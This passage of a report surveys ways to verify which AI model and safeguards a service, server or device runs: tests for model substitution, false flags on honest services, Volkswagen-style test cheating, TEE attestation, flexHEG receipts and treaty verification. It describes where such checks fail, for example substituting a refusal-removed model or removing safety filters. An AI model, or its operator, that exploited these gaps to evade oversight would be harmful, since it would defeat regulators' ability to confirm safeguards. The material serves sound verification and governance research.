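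The detection rate also depends on the question asked. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with its 4-bit copy. One question with many plausible answers detected the copy 42% of the time, while a question with more predictable answers detected it only 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. At the 42% rate, about 72 requests are enough to detect a service that sends a tenth of its traffic to the copy.

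### Honest services that fail

A more sensitive test is also more likely to wrongly flag an honest company for substituting a model. The company may change the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), switch off the model's reasoning mode or add its own instructions, all of which change the answers without changing the weights. *AgentProv* (2026) found that added instructions alone can cause text-based tests to flag an honest company.

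Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured how often tests falsely accuse honest services for coding agents. When an honest service switched off reasoning in a Qwen model, three of the six earlier tests they tried, including Gao's, rejected it every time. When they compared honest services with a single reference set-up, false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as the number of answers collected grew fourfold, because the test was detecting a real but unimportant difference.

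Their remedy is to list every set-up the provider may use, run the genuine model in each, and reject the service only if none of them explains its answers. They give the results as the chance that a test rates a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service, where 0.5 is a coin toss:

| What replaced the claimed model | Gao's test | Best of the six earlier tests | CertClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
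| A model from another family | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Another model from the same developer | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A further-trained or edited version | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A quantized copy | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| A blend with a related model | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The third row includes the substitution that matters most for safety, a version of the Qwen model with its refusals removed. It handled coding tasks so much like the original that checking its behaviour on a small batch of them detected it only 22.5% of the time. CertClaim detected it every time by adding separate questions and comparing the answers with those of the genuine weights. This requires the tester to run between 4 and 16 batches of tasks in each of six to nine set-ups before the audit.

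*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper test for services that substitute another model only some of the time. The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers is under it. A change of settings tends to shift all these probabilities together, so the test first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that remain extremely improbable and, in one set-up, flags the service if more than 7 of 200 do.

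The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. But the test almost never detected the previous release of the same Qwen model when it came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers.

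Mei and colleagues count services that run 8-bit and some 4-bit copies as honest, and services that used another 4-bit format nearly always passed the test when answers were short. CertClaim accepts official 8-bit versions but treats 4-bit ones as substitutes. A customer who cares mainly about quality may be happy with either rule. A safety regulator has reason to be stricter, since Kadadekar found quantized copies that kept their text quality but refused far fewer harmful requests.

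The test results also depend on more than the model's weights. One service that adds its own instructions failed Mei and colleagues' test 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. A safety wrapper that rewrites answers could cause a similar failure even when the weights are correct. A wrapper that only blocks harmful requests doesn't change ordinary answers, so a test made up of ordinary questions would not detect its removal.

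### Questioning a device

All of these studies tested online services or models on the researchers' own computers. The same statistics would apply to a phone or the factory's server, and the verifier would not have to trust a chip maker. If the verifier can read the weights file, comparing hashes is simpler and exact. The statistical test is useful when the file is locked or encrypted, as on many phones.

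Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Gao's test needs at most 12,500 tokens from the device. Even the slow enclave in the Attestable Audits prototype could produce them in under two hours.

Getting a reference is harder. Mei and colleagues' test needs the genuine weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs them too, and says this limits it to open models. A regulator could download Gemma 4 and quantize it in the same way as the copy on the phone. For a Gemini model, the regulator would have to use Gao's test, which needs only answers from a trusted source. Google's cloud could supply those answers, but the version, settings and filters would have to match those on the factory's server, and the regulator would be relying on Google.

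A verifier with no reference can still check whether a system has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights changes which one is more likely. They record the answers and send the same prompts again later. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 online services. In one case, the company confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

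An inspector could record such answers on the day an auditor tests the factory's server and repeat the questions a year later. If the server was already running the wrong model on the first day, the comparison would not reveal it. A software update could also change the answers without changing the weights.

The factory's machines are also harder to test unannounced than an online service, which anyone can question as an ordinary customer. A regulator has to arrange a visit, so the owner knows when the test will take place and on which machine, and a pass applies only to that machine on that day.

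### What a sample can't rule out

However good the reference, the verifier sees only a limited number of answers. If a behaviour occurs at random in a fraction r of answers, the chance that n answers include no example of it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For the 250 answers in Gao's simulations, this gives:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 250 answers include no example | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
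|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the behaviour can appear on any of the questions. If it depends on a condition that the test never creates, such as a particular language or subject, no number of answers will reveal it. A pass is therefore evidence only that the system resembled the reference on questions like these, under these conditions.

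A device can pass a test by behaving differently while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The company programmed the engines to apply their full emissions controls only during official laboratory tests. The cars passed those tests for years, and about 11 million of them were on the road worldwide.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem by accident. It expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be relatively clean, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 it had researchers at West Virginia University fit portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

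Regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency followed up. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but emissions on the road stayed too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, and the agency issued a notice of violation that month. In 2016 the European Commission added road measurements to the approval process for new types of car.

The researchers could measure Volkswagen's exhaust directly during normal driving, so they did not need to read its software. Lu and colleagues apply a similar principle by taking some of their audit tasks from real software projects. The road tests needed only a few cars because the excess emissions occurred during much of their ordinary driving, but they would probably have missed a fault that appeared on one journey in 10,000.

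## Proposals for international agreements: checking data centres and mobile devices

A government needs another country's permission to inspect its data centres or take apart its drones, so an international agreement on AI would have to provide that access as well as set the rules. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine which agreements states could check. They expect checks on data centres to become possible within a few years. They see much less hope of checking detailed rules on AI in mobile devices with sensitive uses, above all weapons.

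They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small sites, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given capability needs, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. A method that works under these conditions should also work in easier ones.

### How a data centre could prove what it ran

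Suppose two rival states agree that their data centres will run only models that have passed certain safety tests. Neither will let the other read its prompts or copy its weights. Harack and colleagues propose that each data centre produce cryptographic commitments, which are hashes of the data it works with. The hashes tie the operator to its records without revealing them. A check on a model's answers would go roughly like this:

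1. While the data centre works, trusted hardware hashes the model, the requests and the answers, and the other state receives the hashes.
2. The other state picks some of the exchanges at random.
3. The data centre's owner sends the original records of those exchanges to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and secured together.
4. The neutral data centre confirms that the records match the hashes and tests whether the exchanges followed the rules.
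5. Both states learn the result, but neither sees the other's secret data.

The operator commits to its records before the other state chooses which to examine, so it cannot follow the rules only when tested, as Volkswagen did with its engines.

The trusted hardware in the first step could be the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that leading AI chips already have, or separate equipment that hashes all the traffic on the network between the chips. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take only months to design, build and install, because older factories can make it and both sides can inspect it. New functions inside AI chips would take years, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. The two methods could run side by side, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)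 develops the network method, which provides raw evidence of what a cluster of chips did. Someone still has to work out whether that complied with the rules.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates depend on governments wanting the system and on parts that do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues concede that it is not fully clear whether anyone can build the neutral data centre.

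The plan already requires both sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, so the later attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs do not refute it. The attacks do make the monitoring essential. Continuous monitoring is feasible in a data centre, where cameras and guards can stay, but not on a drone in flight.

### Why weapons are harder to check

An inspector has to learn something about a weapon's design, software or use to confirm that it complies with a rule. An adversary could use almost any such detail to devise countermeasures. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. In data centres, computers could do the checking without showing anyone the data. Comparable methods for inspecting a weapon are still speculative, so a treaty would require states to reveal secrets about equipment they may have to use in combat.

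An approved weapon can also change. The owner can install different software after the inspector leaves, which the report calls the software update problem. It considers four things that a state might try to prove:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot control certain functions, such as firing | An inspector examines the design and the devices | Reveals the design, and a remote AI system might still give the order |
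| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Limits on its processor, memory or power supply | Reveals the design |
| The approved model is the one installed | The device reports a fingerprint of its model | Needs hardware that nobody is known to have built |
| The army used the device within the rules | Logs that someone examines afterwards | Reveals how the army operates |

Limits on computing power will also become less useful if capable models keep shrinking, as Gemma 4 on phones suggests they will.

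The third claim is the one a regulator would want proved about the factory's server. In the least speculative design, both states watch the model being loaded onto the device in a secure facility. The device encrypts the model with a key that only its hardware holds, then reports a fingerprint of the encrypted copy. Inspectors could read the fingerprint again later, perhaps even from battlefield wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues guess that the hardware and facilities might take several years to create. A stricter version would permanently bind one model to one device, but the army could then never update the model.

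Logging needs no speculative technology. The device could release only hashes of its records during a war, and the state could produce the records themselves months or years later. But a weapon on a long deployment may not have room to store all its records. The state would also have to let foreign experts read the records, unless someone could turn the laws of war into a test that a computer can apply.

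The argument is convincing for weapons, although calling the obstacle political understates the technical part. Even two states that fully trusted each other's inspectors would lack a proven way to show which model a drone carries. The argument is less convincing for other devices. The report chose weapons as the hardest case and says it has probably missed approaches that would suit civilian devices. A factory has trade secrets, but a regulator, unlike a foreign state, can have legal powers to enter the building. Even with that access, the software update problem remains.

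States have sometimes accepted intrusive checks on weapons. New ways to verify missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree, in a 1987 treaty, to give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But rival states have placed no similar limits on most conventional arms. Harack and colleagues expect any future agreement to focus on the AI-enabled weapons that pose the greatest risks.

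### Is the tested model the deployed one?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assess a narrower problem, proving that a state trained, tested and deployed the same model. They rate its feasibility as "medium" and estimate that development would take one to four years. They would compare hashes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), much as *Attestable Audits* later did. They considered the problem nearly solved in principle but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

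Both judgements have held up well. Attestable Audits, PAL\*M and the test of Gemini in Google's cloud all appeared within two years, but none showed that the method works against a state that owns the machine. Scher and Thiergart warned that high confidence could take several years if existing chips had unrepairable flaws. AMD's decision not to fix TEE.fail makes that delay more likely.

They are more cautious about safeguards. To show that a filter screens everything a model does, a state must prove that it has declared every running copy and that the filter runs on each. They think the best way to meet the first condition is to keep the weights inside one closely monitored data centre. Open-weight models such as Gemma 4 fail this condition. To check the second, a trusted facility could rerun a sample of requests through the filter and compare the results with those the operator declared.

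Where the technology is not ready, Scher and Thiergart would often send people instead, such as inspectors who watch the tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine people and technology in six layers, each of which should provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
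- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

In the chip layer, the hardware would certify a record of the work it had done, which Baker and colleagues call a hardware-backed workload certificate. One unsolved problem is how to confirm the code, model and data behind such a record when the operator may be trying to disguise them. Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to bypass the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes are closest to being ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

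The six layers cover uses of thousands of high-end chips for months at a time, so the factory's server is far too small to be covered. Whistleblowing could still help there in principle, but perhaps only one or two technicians would know that someone had switched off the filter.

### A processor that keeps receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, proposes building the checks into the hardware. Its design, called flexHEG, places a second chip, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. The guarantee processor has access to all the data and instructions that go in and out, and uses them to produce signed "receipts" that state what data the AI chip processed and how.

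For a model in use, the receipts could show:

- that the model had passed the training checks or tests that the rules require
- that particular safeguards against misuse were in place
- that an automated monitor was watching the model's behaviour

Guarantee processors on different machines could combine their receipts into a summary. From this summary, a regulator might learn only that a certain model had never run without its safeguards, and nothing about the prompts or weights. A chain of receipts could record a model's path from training through every machine that received it, while an ordinary attestation describes what one machine loaded.

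This would take new hardware. The guarantee processor should ideally have an open-source design, so that rival states can examine it. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips and all their memory, which today's TEEs only partly protect from someone with physical access. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. States would have to monitor the factories that make these parts.

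Petrie and colleagues say the necessary security could take several years to develop. Early versions might use an existing network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Even a perfect receipt covers only what the chip can detect. If a model searches a computer system for weaknesses, the chip cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. On a drone, the guarantee processor could in theory report which limits the software contains. But a government might replace the whole chip when war breaks out, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing that "a very difficult problem".

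### What two surveys consider ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms in April. In September, *Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, rated twenty ways to govern models in use. A dash means the survey has no rating for that item.

| Mechanism | April survey | September survey |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | – |
| Filters on a model's output | – | Deployable now |
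| Attestation from a TEE | Needs research on AI chips | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | – | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years |
| FlexHEG receipts | Needs research | – |
| Off-switches built into chips | Need research | – |
| Training that starts only if several parties approve | Speculative | – |

The surveys seem to disagree about attestation because they judge it by different standards. In April, Ansari asked whether attestation on AI chips was good enough for regulators to rely on. *Beyond Training* asks whether the underlying technology exists and only needs to be built into products.

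One reason for the April rating was that NVIDIA's protection did not yet work across several GPUs, a claim for which Ansari cited a 2025 source. Asad and Grunseid have since measured it on eight GPUs at once. Eight GPUs are enough for the factory's server, but not for a training run on thousands of chips.

Neither survey tested any equipment. The April ratings come from published research, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The September ratings also draw on four vendors' documentation as of May 2026. A second person rated seven of the twenty items and agreed exactly on five.

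"Deployable now" means only that some vendor sells the basic technology. *Beyond Training* separately judged each item against twelve combinations of adversary and skill. It found attestation adequate in two of them, but did not find certificates for each answer adequate in any. The survey does not separately rate models on people's own devices, and treats them as a gap in its coverage.

The April survey is optimistic partly because attacks would be hard to scale. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. Inspectors would therefore need hardware that shows signs of tampering, but it wouldn't have to be unbreakable. This is reassuring for a treaty on huge training runs, where cheating takes many chips, but not for the factory's server, where one successful attack may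 be enough.

### Chips already sold and small models

Protections built into new chips do not cover chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop these protections, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Network equipment and sensors could cover existing chips sooner, but only after those chips have been located.

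*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals and finds that this problem gets too little attention. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

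Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track new chips, because so few companies make them. They expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail first. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, though Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

A treaty could set its limits lower to cover small machines, but research cited by Ansari warns that it would then affect a great deal of harmless academic and business computing. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG would govern only the most powerful models. They suggest that a model trained on protected chips could be barred from ever leaving them, which would keep its safeguards in place wherever it ran. That might work for future models whose makers agree to it, but it can't for models that people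 have already downloaded.

### Who holds the keys to a locked chip

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a model without its safeguards, or by stopping the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months. Ansari describes a similar proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Such a lock would prevent a violation instead of only reporting it, as a receipt does.

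Whoever controls the licences could also cut off a rival's hospitals or army. A few countries dominate the production of advanced chips, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist giving those producers a remote off-switch. The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic, a company in its own country. Harack and colleagues doubt that armies would tolerate equipment that might shut itself down.

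Petrie and colleagues reply that every rule could require approval from several major states, and Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that any enforcement should require more than one party's consent. This would make abuse harder, but Harack and colleagues point out that in an emergency, a small group with a veto could block a shutdown that everyone else wanted. Nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and Ansari lists basic open questions, such as what happens when one party does not respond.

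The simpler answer is to remove the chip's ability to stop anyone's work and keep the receipts. Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG would then give states no new coercive power. That is true of the chip itself, but a government could still order companies to hand over their receipts. Baker and colleagues also warn that checking alone can expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

### What the law requires in late 2026

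Neither of Ansari's surveys identifies a law or international agreement that makes device owners prove which AI model and safeguards their devices run. *Beyond Training* examined the main rules based on computing power:

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and puts extra duties on its developer.
- An American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
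- Britain's approach is still taking shape and is not statutory.

The thresholds in all three concern training and impose no duties on running a model afterwards. Even for training, regulators rely on the figures developers report. According to Ansari, none of the three has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

The surveys concentrate on rules about computing power and do not cover every national law, so a narrower duty to check AI models on devices could still exist in a field such as medical equipment or vehicles. The EU's age-verification project requires attestation from the phone's hardware, but it checks the app and not an AI model. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon keeps the models off devices altogether, so there is no on-device model to check.

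No treaty provides for checking which AI model and safeguards run on devices the vendor does not control. In April, Ansari found that international proposals for controlling AI hardware were still concepts or in early negotiation. In talks on autonomous weapons, states have been moving towards voluntary measures that each adopts publicly. Harack and colleagues report that states generally interpret the rules for themselves and show other countries very little of how they apply them.
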